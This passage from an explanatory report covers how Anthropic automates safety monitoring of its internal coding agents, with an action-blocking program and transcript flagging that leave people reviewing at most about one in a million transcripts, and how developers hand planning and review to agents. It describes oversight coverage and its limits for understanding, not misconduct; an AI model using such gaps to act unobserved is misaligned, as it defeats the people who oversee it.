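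Anthropic has also automated most of the safety monitoring of these agents. About 30,000 were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform. A program checked every action before it ran and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review, and about 50 of the most serious cases reached a person. Business Today reports that one or two of every 1,000 transcripts were flagged, which implies a total of 50 million to 100 million a week. People therefore saw at most one in a million through this channel. They may see many more when they review the results of their own tasks, but there are too many for staff to read them all.

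Individual developers are doing something similar on a small scale. In the Reddit discussions that Park and colleagues analysed, some had one agent review another's code and send it back until it was clean. Others had agents interview them to find gaps in a plan. Developers also turned instructions they kept repeating into automatic checks. One claimed that with a good enough plan, agents could run "for days without interruption". Agents are taking over parts of planning and review, the higher-level stages where people now do most of their supervising.

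Choosing goals is harder to hand over to AI than carrying out tasks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* states that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but is far behind them in judging which goals to pursue. The company compares these kinds of work to the stages of a career, in which a new employee fixes a broken export button, a more experienced one investigates why the network slows down, and the most senior people decide what the team should build next quarter.

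If developers move to higher-level decisions as their agents take over the lower-level ones, each decision will matter more but come up less often. A team might fix 50 bugs in a quarter but choose its next product only once. Anthropic's staff intervened less as the agent succeeded more, which is consistent with this. Developers will stay as busy as they are now only if they take on more projects or if each project needs much more thought.

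Some developers deliberately keep doing part of their old work. One developer on Reddit regularly rewrote a risky piece of code without the agent, "just to keep the map in my head". Bainbridge recommended much the same for plant operators in 1983.
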